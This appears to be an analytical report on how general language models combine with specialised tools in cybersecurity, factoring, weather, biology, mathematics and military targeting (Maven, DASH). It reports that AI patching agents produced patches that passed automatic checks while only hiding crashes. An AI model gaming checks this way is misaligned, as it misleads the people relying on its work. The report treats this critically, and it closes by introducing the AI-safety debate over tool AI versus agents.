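Fuzzing and all the finalists missed two flaws that lay behind several steps of encryption or similar transformations. The models missed them because their errors accumulated from step to step.

Repair depended far more on the language model. Older automatic repair tools use templates, search heuristics or constraint solving. Xia and colleagues note that these tools scale poorly and produce a limited variety of patches, and no finalist relied on them to write its patches. A system that could only find flaws would have missed nearly all the points for patches and links, which made up almost 80% of Team Atlanta's score.

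Zhang and colleagues tested how much a general agent could do without the teams' elaborate systems. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an input that triggered each of the 63 flaws. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it correctly patched 33 of them for about $120 in total, or $3.60 per correct patch. A minimal patching agent from Team Atlanta fixed 31 for about $222. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably combined plain fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

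Both agents also produced many patches that passed every automatic check but were wrong. Experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's apparent successes (20 of 53) and 46% of the other agent's. Some patches only hid the crash, for example by capping an endless loop instead of fixing its exit condition. The corresponding error rates were 16% for Atlantis and 21% for Buttercup, which tested patches against several triggering inputs. So conventional checks around a model can still improve its work considerably, even when the model could write a plausible patch alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

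### Factoring records with help from coding agents

In September 2026 two engineers used general models differently, to improve a narrow tool. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. The security company RSA once published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The record set in 2020 was the factoring of RSA-250, which has 829 bits. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) puts the computation at about 2,700 core-years (equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years), using the open-source program CADO-NFS.

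CADO-NFS uses the number field sieve, a method that looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the target. A small example is 91:

10² − 3² = 91, so 91 = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13

For a large number, the program first chooses polynomials that make the search efficient. It then collects billions of numerical relations, a stage called sieving. Finally, it solves an enormous system of equations to combine the relations into the two squares.

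On September 3, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit number RSA-260. According to kjfriedo's summary of Lu's account, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Cognition's Devin agents helped move the sieving and equation solving onto graphics processors (GPUs), tune the settings and organise the runs. The summary describes no new algorithm. The computation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu values at roughly $414,000. Sieving took 3,813 of those GPU-days, and Lu estimates that the new code made it about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method.

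The number itself was harder than the previous record. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on RSA-250, expected RSA-260 to need about three times as much computation, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gives the two primes and says only that he found them "with Claude". Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that RSA-2048, a size in common use, remains out of reach of ordinary computers.

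Factoring suits this approach because anyone can check the answer with a single multiplication, but software patches have no such test, as the patches rejected by experts in the AI Cyber Challenge showed.

Agentless is evidence about working without an orchestrator, and the plain fuzzing runs are evidence about working without a general model at all. The factoring records aren't evidence about either, because a general model did much of its work before the main computation began. A narrow program still does the sieving, and someone with the finished code could run it without a language model. The agents' contribution is harder to judge, since experts in CADO-NFS might have made the same improvements by hand. The tenfold saving is for the new code as a whole, including Lu's own work on it.

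## What does a general model add to specialised scientific tools?

A finished weather forecasting program, like a factoring program, can run without a general model, even though the newest forecasting programs are machine-learned models. Biomedical research and mathematics rely much more on general models, but for different reasons.

### Weather forecasts without a coordinator

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two global forecasting systems. The older, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. The newer, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), is a neural network that learned from decades of weather data to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead. It uses each prediction as the input for the next, so 40 rounds make a ten-day forecast.

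*Beyond Resolution* (2025), which evaluates weather data for renewable energy in the Alps, calls AIFS the first fully operational AI-based global weather model. ECMWF put it into service in February 2025 and in July added an ensemble, which runs the forecast 51 times with small variations to estimate its uncertainty. AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional system. The energy figure is for making forecasts, so it probably excludes training.

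All of this happens in a fixed workflow. At set times, software collects observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations, and combines them with a recent forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. The forecasting model starts from this estimate, called the analysis, and more software turns the model's output into maps and data files.

AIFS still depends on the physical system, because it starts from the IFS analysis and was trained on past analyses. It is usually more accurate than the IFS. ECMWF's own paper, *AIFS* (2024), reports a "step change" in skill, including better rainfall forecasts in the tropics. The results depend partly on the reference data. For temperatures high in the atmosphere, AIFS did worse than the IFS when measured against ECMWF's analysis, but better when measured against balloon data. The analysis comes partly from the physical model, so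 it may favour the IFS.

The 2024 version also produced somewhat smoother weather maps than the IFS, which can improve a model's average score while making it less useful. Suppose a storm brings gusts 20 knots above average to one of two harbours. A forecast that puts the storm at the wrong harbour is off by 20 knots at both, while a forecast of average wind is off at only one:

```
storm at the wrong harbour:   20² + 20² = 800
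average wind at both:         20² +  0² = 400
```

By this measure, the forecast without a storm is twice as good, but the one that warns of a storm would probably be more useful to a port. ECMWF trained the later ensemble version with a different score, which rewards a realistic spread of outcomes. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two ensembles on wind speed near the ground and found that the physical one still performed better in some cases. The data covered a short period that did not include every season, and ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026.

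Weather forecasting is the clearest case of narrow tools performing at the highest level without a general coordinator. ECMWF doesn't need a language model to make a forecast, though one could help a harbour master work out what the forecast means for the pilots.

### AlphaFold in scientists' hands

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and predicts its three-dimensional shape, with a confidence score for each part. The 2020 version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Predictions that score about 90 are roughly as good as experimental results. DeepMind and its partners have since published predictions for over 200 million proteins, so using AlphaFold often just means looking up a structure. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins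 bind to DNA and small molecules, and Boltz is an open model of the same kind.

Scientists usually coordinate these tools themselves. They decide which protein matters, whether a low-confidence region affects their question and what to test in the laboratory. When they repeat the same steps often, they automate them. In protein design, for example, one tool generates a shape, a second proposes amino-acid sequences that might fold into it, and AlphaFold predicts the shape each sequence will take. A short program then discards the sequences whose predicted shape differs too much from the intended one. This process can screen thousands of candidates, but a scientist still chooses the goal, the cut-off and which candidates to make.

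A general model could take over some of these choices. The *SMDD-Bench Leaderboard* tests how well language-model agents design small molecules using Boltz and a tool that predicts how the body would process a compound. GPT-5.4 passed 40.2% of the tasks, but nearly all the tasks it passed involved lead optimisation, which means improving a molecule that already looks promising. It passed 57.6% of the lead optimisation tasks, 1.7% of the tasks that required assembling a molecule from fragments, and none of those that required finding interaction points.

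Even the 57.6% may not require a general model. A conventional search program could make small changes to a molecule, score each version with the same tools and keep the best. Including such a program in the leaderboard would make it easier to judge the value of a language model.

### How Biomni chooses and combines tools

Biomni, Drexler's example in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, gives its language model 105 software packages and 59 databases as well as the 150 specialised tools. To choose the tools, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Biomni*, 2025) had a language model read 2,500 recent preprints from 25 fields of biology and list the tasks, software and databases used in them. The researchers then reviewed about 1,900 common tasks and left out anything a language model could easily program for itself. The remaining tools include specialised AI models, complex analyses and laboratory protocols.

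When a scientist asks a question, a language model first selects the relevant tools, packages and databases. The orchestrator then writes a numbered plan and a program that carries out the first part. It reads the output or error message, revises the plan and writes more code until it has an answer.

In eight tests based on real research tasks, Biomni averaged between 6 and 24 steps, depending on the task. It used up to four specialised tools and between one and eight ordinary software packages. The general model therefore did much of its work by programming with standard software. The tools for querying large online databases also contain a general language model, which turns a plain-language question into a database query.

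Huang and colleagues report that Biomni's scores on these tests were on average 402% higher than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without tools. This figure is misleading because the model alone scored at or near zero on some tasks, so even a modest score counts as a very large relative gain. Biomni scored on average 43% higher than a coding agent that could call functions and run code. It also did 20% better than a version of itself that called tools one at a time instead of combining them in programs.

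The results on question-answering tests are easier to interpret:

| Test | Model alone | Coding agent | Biomni | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about biological databases | not given | 40.8% | 74.4% | 74.7% |
| Biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 6.0% | 12.8% | 17.3% | not given |

The 34-point lead on database questions is partly due to preparation, because the researchers had refined Biomni's database tools on 45 similar questions. They did not do this for Humanity's Last Exam, where Biomni answered only two or three more of the 52 questions correctly than the coding agent.

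A general model with good tools can still misjudge their results. In one case study, a scientist gave Biomni 458 files of wearable sensor data and asked about body heat after meals. Biomni reported that core body temperature rose by an average of 2.19°C, and by as much as 15.56°C in one participant. A 15°C rise in core temperature would be fatal. The sensors had measured skin temperature, which changes when someone pulls up a blanket or steps outside. Biomni's code ran without a problem, and nothing in the system flagged the result as impossible.

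Scientists have nevertheless found Biomni useful. In its first nine months, more than 15,000 of them asked it to automate 100,000 workflows, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

### Changing the model that runs Biomni

In *HeurekaBench*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) kept Biomni's tools fixed and changed the language model in charge. They wrote 50 open-ended questions based on findings in recent single-cell papers, and another language model marked the answers from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.58, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 2.08 and Qwen3-32B scored 1.47. MedGemma-27B, which Google trained for medicine, scored 1.53, about the same as a general model of similar size. Its specialised knowledge apparently didn't help it much in planning an analysis.

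When the step that selects relevant tools was turned off, GPT-OSS-120B's score on 12 questions that required specialised tools fell from 2.15 to 1.56, while a larger Qwen model's score fell only from 1.92 to 1.80.

A comparison of whole systems provides less support for Biomni's large toolset. With Claude Sonnet 4 as its coordinating model, Biomni scored 2.31 on a subset of 22 questions, while a rival agent with a standard set of bioinformatics packages scored 2.34. CellVoyager, which follows a more rigid sequence of planning, coding and interpretation, scored 2.03. Panigrahi and colleagues attribute CellVoyager's lower score partly to its limited ability to fix faulty code.

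The most informative successor to these tests uses much newer models. Akyürek, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *DrugDiscoveryBench*, adapted Biomni's environment for 82 tasks in early drug research, such as finding a compound in a patent or ranking possible drug targets. Scientists from the field wrote the tasks, each of which takes an expert between 3 and 12 steps. The results below all use mini-SWE-agent, so the harness and the 226 Biomni functions stay the same and only the model changes:

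| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 29.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.8% |

Tu and Qu (2026), in *Phylo x Scale Labs*, conclude from the same benchmark that the choice of model matters far less than people think. That is reasonable for the top three models, which score within five points of each other, but the best model solves more than twice as many tasks as the worst. Tu and Qu also work for Phylo, which sells a version of Biomni that can run on any model. They are right that the harness matters too, since a different one raised GPT-5.5 from 40.6% to 51.6% and GLM 5.2 from 24.4% to 37.8%. *BiomniBench*, a test of 100 data-analysis tasks, also found that changing the harness moved scores more than a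 new generation of models did.

Many of the failures were in planning. Akyürek, Tu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Can Coding Agents Tackle Early-Stage Drug Discovery?*, an earlier report on the project. The task was to find the melanoma gene with the most disease-causing variants. Three agents correctly restricted their search to genes linked to melanoma, but then counted each gene's variants for every disease, so they chose genes such as BRCA2, which is better known for breast cancer. In another task, an agent meant to predict how the body breaks down a drug ran the prediction on a zinc ion, and the tool could not detect that the question made no sense.

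The researchers then gave three agents a playbook for each task, in which an expert had set out the steps and the tools but not the answer. Between them, the agents solved 76 of the 82 tasks according to Scale Labs' *DrugDiscoveryBench* leaderboard, or 80 according to the paper's abstract. Without playbooks, agents had already solved 64 tasks between them. That total comes from a larger number of models and settings, so the playbooks probably helped with more than 12 tasks. But they probably helped with far fewer than Tu and Qu's comparison suggests, because it sets the combined result of three agents against the score of a single unaided agent, which solved half of the tasks.

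Better narrow tools can also reduce the demands on the general model. Tu and Qu describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents a tool that retrieves biological data the same way every time. Accuracy rose above 90% and the choice of model mattered much less. Anthropic thinks agents have advanced more slowly in biology than in software partly because such tools are scarce and partly because results are hard to check automatically.

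Developers of newer systems mostly still use a general model to coordinate the tools. Claude Science, Anthropic's research product, connects to more than 60 scientific databases and runs on the company's ordinary models (Quartz, 2026). *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), which describes an agent for drug discovery, leaves open whether a model trained for the field would do better, but predicts that future systems will combine general coding agents with specialised infrastructure. *BioDyad* (2026), which builds on Biomni's resources, beat the best previous score on a benchmark of biomedical machine learning. However, the comparison did not hold the language model constant, so the improvement may not come from the tools.

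### From specialist provers to general models

In 2024 the best AI systems for competition mathematics were specialists. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program called the kernel can check every step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a version of Gemini first translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on. A second language model searches for proofs. Its reward was 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), so no person had to mark its attempts. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants and trains on those before retrying the original.

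AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model that suggests extra points and lines for a diagram with a conventional program that deduces what follows from them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total.

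A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the questions and wrote the proofs in ordinary English, within the contest's time limit. DeepMind had given its model extra training in mathematics, so it wasn't an unmodified general model. But the same kind of model could now do the translation, the algebra and the geometry.

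An expert has to check a proof written in English, which can take months for a research result. General models therefore started to use Lean, a proof checker, as a tool. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists results on the 2025 Putnam, a university contest with 12 problems. Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, solved 11. AxiomProver solved all 12, and so did Numina-Lean-Agent, which connects the general coding agent Claude Code to Lean. A general model with a checker could thus match systems built for the purpose, although the systems may have used very different amounts of computing.

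Lean has since also become useful in research. Numina-Lean-Agent worked with two experts to formalise the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, a result in analysis. Another agent, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the Fields Medal-winning proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. For 8 dimensions it built on a plan that people had prepared, but for 24 it worked from the original paper. Specialist systems are still in use. AxiomProver and Aristotle, which uses a model fine-tuned to search for proofs, have both produced Lean proofs for open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

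Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For instance, its natural numbers include 0, and subtracting 5 from 3 in them gives 0. If a model carelessly translates a question about positive integers, Lean may verify a valid proof of a different statement. Someone who understands the question, or another general model, still has to compare the formal statement with the original question.

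### Why the four fields differ

Three differences between the fields help explain how much each one needs a general model:

| Field | Does the question stay the same? | Can software check the answer? | How often do tools need a new combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes, every day | Yes, against later observations | Rarely |
| Protein structure | Yes for the prediction, no for its uses | Partly, with confidence scores | Rarely in prediction, often in research |
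| Biomedical research | No | Seldom | In most projects |
| Mathematics | No | Yes, once the problem is in Lean | Few tools, but new arguments each time |

A reliable way to check answers doesn't by itself favour narrow tools, because it lets developers train either kind of system on a huge number of examples. Weather forecasts and mathematical proofs can both be checked very well, yet specialised models still do the forecasting, while general models have taken over much of the work of finding proofs. A specialised model can learn to answer the same question repeatedly with little computation, but a general model can draw on what it has learned elsewhere when each problem is new.

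The form of the data probably matters as well. Proofs are text, which language models handle best, whereas a forecast consists of millions of numbers on a grid. Even a very capable language model would be a slow and expensive way to calculate them. It could write a forecasting program instead, but that program would be another narrow tool.

In biomedical research, the playbooks come closest to isolating the third difference because they removed the need to work out a new combination of tools. With them, agents solved many of the tasks they had previously failed. But a language model still carried out each playbook, so it could interpret a vague step or recover from an error. Running the same playbooks as ordinary code would show how many of the tasks still need a general model after an expert has made the plan.

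## What changed when the Maven targeting system gained and then replaced its language model?

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which helps military staff find and choose targets, worked for years without a language model, unlike Biomni, which had one from the start. Maven gained Anthropic's Claude around late 2024, and in 2026 the Pentagon replaced Claude with general models from other companies. These changes allow a rough before-and-after comparison, although much of Maven is classified and most of the figures come from people with a stake in it.

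### Maven before the language model

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI into military operations. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then became the main contractor.

The military was collecting far more images than its analysts could look at. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Maven's image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. A person then checks the label.

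Maven also brings data together on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. When a user selects a target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The software then passes the request up the chain of command for approval. This fixed workflow connects narrow tools, and people make the decisions.

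Much of the benefit may come from joining up the data, which doesn't require AI. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, says that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software eliminated the collecting and changed nothing else, the same work would take 3% of the time:

1 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 33 times faster

Cukor's percentages are an offhand estimate, but other officials describe the same problem. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move targets by hand between eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives a similar official count of "six, eight, ten" systems that Maven has replaced.

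The best evidence on this early version comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held to develop it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, with about 20 staff, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Many people consider that wartime cell the most efficient in US military history.

That hundredfold reduction in staff did not involve a language model. However, Probasco doesn't say how the corps measured performance, and the exercises used practice targets. Computers and networks had also improved over two decades, so the reduction wasn't due to image recognition alone.

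In this version, Maven still relied on people for general ability, including adapting the system to new tools and conditions. The 20 soldiers decided which detections mattered and what to do about them. At least 21 software and AI companies worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing. They could connect sensors that were not part of the original design, and in February 2023 they added the Space Force's operations. When a change in the weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and asked the developers to improve it.

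### How much faster did the language model make it?

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer that connects Maven to language models. According to CSIS, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency later told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that image recognition had increased targeting speed tenfold and language models had increased it a further fivefold.

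If the two gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold. Suppose a targeting job once took 500 minutes:

| Version | Time | Time saved by the latest addition |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 500 minutes | – |
| With image recognition | 50 minutes | 450 minutes |
| With a language model as well | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

The language model accounts for less than a tenth of the total time saved, but it raises the number of jobs a team can finish in a day from about one to about five for every 50 minutes of staff time.

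Image recognition was added before the language model, which affects how much credit each gets. Part of the language model's work was to find patterns in thousands of image-recognition results, so it would have had much less to work with if it had come first. The official may also have had a reason to credit image recognition generously, because the agency produced Maven's image-recognition models. The Pentagon's digital and AI office managed the text-based functions, so the official had a less obvious motive to overstate the fivefold figure. But no published source describes the task, the staff or the measurement behind either number.

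Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, claims a much larger improvement. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports him saying that planning 1,000 strikes in one day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. With 40-hour weeks, that would cut the labour from 4,000 hours to four. Palantir sells the system, and Sankar's figure doesn't separate the language model's effect from that of image recognition or the shared map.

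CSIS reports that the United States used Maven, which by then had a language model, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before Maven. This increase is smaller than the fiftyfold increase in planning speed, but the number of aircraft and munitions also limits how many targets a military can hit. None of these figures measures how often the military chose the right target.

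### Was Claude an interface or an orchestrator?

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible plans. They can also look for patterns in image-recognition results over time. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe several tools that use a language model:

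- Maven Threads answers questions about documents that a user uploads.
- Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's information and tools.
- Maven Logic lets users build functions that call a language model, without writing code.
- A library of disclosure rules helps staff decide which intelligence they can share with allies.

Only Agent Studio clearly resembles an orchestrator, if its assistants choose their own tool calls. A user could also build a fixed workflow in Maven Logic that calls the language model for a single step, such as summarising a report.

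In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an assistant about conditions on a battlefield, receives several proposed plans, and advances parts of one through the same interface. The video illustrated planned features. In Palantir's examples from March 2026, Maven takes in detections from outside software or a drone, and an agent answers questions about them or recommends next steps. These examples show that an agent can work with detections from other tools, but not how often military staff use one this way.

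Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, describes a more limited role. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, she compares the military's version of Claude to a chatbot that sits on top of existing software, appears only in certain places and has no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. If so, Claude was mainly an interface that turned a large amount of information into something an officer could read.

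Other reports make Claude sound more important. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* relays a claim by Washington Post sources that Claude was a key part of the campaign in Iran, but it attributes real-time targeting and target ranking to Maven as a whole. Maven already had image recognition and an algorithm for ranking strike options, so the report doesn't establish that Claude coordinated these tools.

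Kahn's account is compatible with a large gain in speed. An officer who can ask for every detection near a bridge in the past week may save hours of searching, even if the officer still chooses every next step. The account also allows for Agent Studio's assistants orchestrating some of the work, since an agent can call databases and planning tools without being able to launch anything. But on the public evidence, the main route from detection to strike was still a workflow that predated Claude and in which people made the decisions.

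### How hard was it to replace Claude?

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

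Sources disagreed about how hard it would be to replace the model. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is simple. But Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* cites two people familiar with the matter who said Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude. One of them expected Palantir to rebuild parts of the software.

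Reuters' wording, "built using Anthropic's Claude code", could refer to the coding agent Claude Code. If so, Claude may have written some of these workflows, which could have kept working without it, and any need to rebuild them would have come from the Pentagon's order. But if a workflow included prompts that Claude had to read at run time, another model might interpret them differently.

Officials also expected the change to take time. In mid-March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said integrating with classified systems takes a lot of work and that he couldn't easily turn on other models. Kahn pointed out that even installing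 Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In September, Michael said that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", along with about 90% of classified work overall (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Sankar said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without operational impact. He said the new models included Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron and models from xAI, OpenAI and Google.

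These accounts are mostly compatible. Connecting a new model may take minutes, while security reviews, new prompts and staff training take months. If Stanley's estimate was right, the transition began in mid-April at the earliest, and Michael's "months ago" suggests that Maven had switched models by about July. The June report covers classified systems in general, so Maven could have switched before or after it. It is still unclear whether Palantir had to rebuild much of the software, because Sankar's claim is only about the effect on operations.

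The people who say the change went well have the most to gain from saying so. Michael led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and has to defend the decision to drop it. Sankar's company, Palantir, would lose business if Maven depended on a supplier the government had banned, and he says the ability to switch models is driving Palantir's commercial growth. Reuters' sources are anonymous, so their interests are unknown. Kahn has no obvious commercial interest, but she was predicting difficulties before the replacement happened.

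Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He was relaying their opinions secondhand and didn't say which version of Claude they had used. If they compared a new ChatGPT with an older Claude, their preference would partly reflect a year of general progress in language models.

How a model connects to other software may matter more than which model it is. An unnamed official told Vincent that a person can do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to missing connections in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where users could not build agents or give a model access to their inboxes. This is one person's estimate, and GenAI.mil is separate from Maven, but it suggests that even a strong model is much less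 useful when it can't reach a user's tools.

The Pentagon replaced Claude with several other general models, but no measurements of the effect were published. If operations really continued as before, the other models may do Claude's job about equally well, or Maven's performance may have depended little on any language model. Only a test with the language model removed could distinguish these explanations, and the replacement was not such a test. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) confirms that the ban survived a challenge in September, but the ban still lets the military use other suppliers' language models.

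The Pentagon's spending decisions suggest that it saw Maven as separate from Claude. On 9 March, soon after the order to remove Claude, the deputy defence secretary wrote that Maven would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. He evidently expected the shared map, image recognition and workflows to remain valuable with a different language model.

### Machine plans in the Air Force's DASH experiments

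The US Air Force has published more precise figures on planning, a task that Maven's language model may also have helped with. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared their results with those of military staff.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) covers the first two experiments. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account of the third.

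| Experiment | Staff | Software | Validity of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | No time given | Seven times faster | Software made no more mistakes than staff |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some software plans would not have worked |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | 97% for the best software, 48% for staff |

In DASH-2, participants had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Counting both good and bad plans, the software produced 1.25 a second, 400 times the staff's rate of one every 320 seconds. An officer who receives ten plans in eight seconds still has to find the ones that work, and the published times don't include that check.

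The mistakes were hard to spot. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said a plan might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can block the sensor's view of the target. He blamed the two-week development period, which left too little time to build in checks.

The Air Force reported much better plans in DASH-3, held that September. Seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force's laboratory in Las Vegas, worked on problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. The 97% figure is for the best tool only, and the Air Force hasn't published the others' scores. A fair comparison would compare the best tool with the best group of staff, or the average tool with the average group. The Air Force also says the software was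 up to 90% faster, although a fall from 19 minutes to under one minute would be a reduction of about 95%.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers chose unfamiliar problems and put the staff under time pressure. Most of the staff had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the staff often forgot or misremembered details. The experiment therefore tested people on new information under stress, and experienced planners on a familiar problem would probably do better than 48%.

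The best tool also had considerable human help. Before the experiment began, its developers standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The time of under a minute does not include this work. In the port example, the equivalent work is turning "should we close tomorrow?" into inputs for a weather model and a scheduler.

DASH-3 may not have tested the kind of mistake that spoiled plans in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. A tool could respond correctly to the closed airfield and still send an infrared weapon into cloud.

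### Were the planning tools language models?

The Air Force hasn't named the companies or said what kind of software they used, and the seven teams may have used different methods. Some evidence points to language models. Henley reports that the organisers watched for hallucinations, a term people mostly use for false statements by generative AI, and found none. Ohlund warned that language models may not know military jargon, which suggests that at least some teams used or considered them.

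Other details would suit an optimiser, a program that searches for the best option under fixed rules. Fuel, distance, timing and weapon ranges are numbers, and matching weapons to targets is a standard optimisation problem. The best tool's data preparation also resembles what an optimiser needs, though clean data helps a language model too. A team could have used a language model to read the guidance and an optimiser to calculate the plan.

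The DASH results, including the infrared mistake, can't show whether general models plan better than specialised ones. Suppose an infrared weapon has a 90% chance of hitting its target in clear weather and a radar-guided one has a 70% chance. An optimiser with only these two numbers will always choose the infrared weapon. If cloud cuts that weapon's chance to 10%, the optimiser can account for the change only if a developer has included cloud cover and the lower figure. A language model may have been trained on text saying that cloud blocks infrared light and still fail to apply that fact.

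Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force wants them to become microservices, small programs that each do one job within a larger command system. Its planning framework has 13 steps, and DASH-3 tested only the one that generates possible plans. If the Air Force built a tool for every step and each was right 97% of the time, only about two-thirds of the final plans would be free of mistakes, assuming no errors were corrected along the way.

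The framework already specifies the steps, so ordinary code could run the 13 tools in order when a problem fits the framework. For now, staff have to correct the software's mistakes. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part in DASH-3, described some of the machine-generated plans as "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point.

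## Is a portfolio with an orchestrator a general agent?

In the Air Force's experiments, software proposed plans and officers decided what to do with them. Writers on AI safety have argued since 2012 about whether very capable AI could stay in that advisory role. A port's tools and their orchestrator already form an agent in the plain sense that they pursue a goal over several steps, at least until the orchestrator has answered the request. These writers disagree about whether such a system will also have goals that outlast the request.

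### Tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the risks of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces the argument. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best serve some aim, based on a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the result to the user, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and that such a tool would have no reason to mislead anyone.

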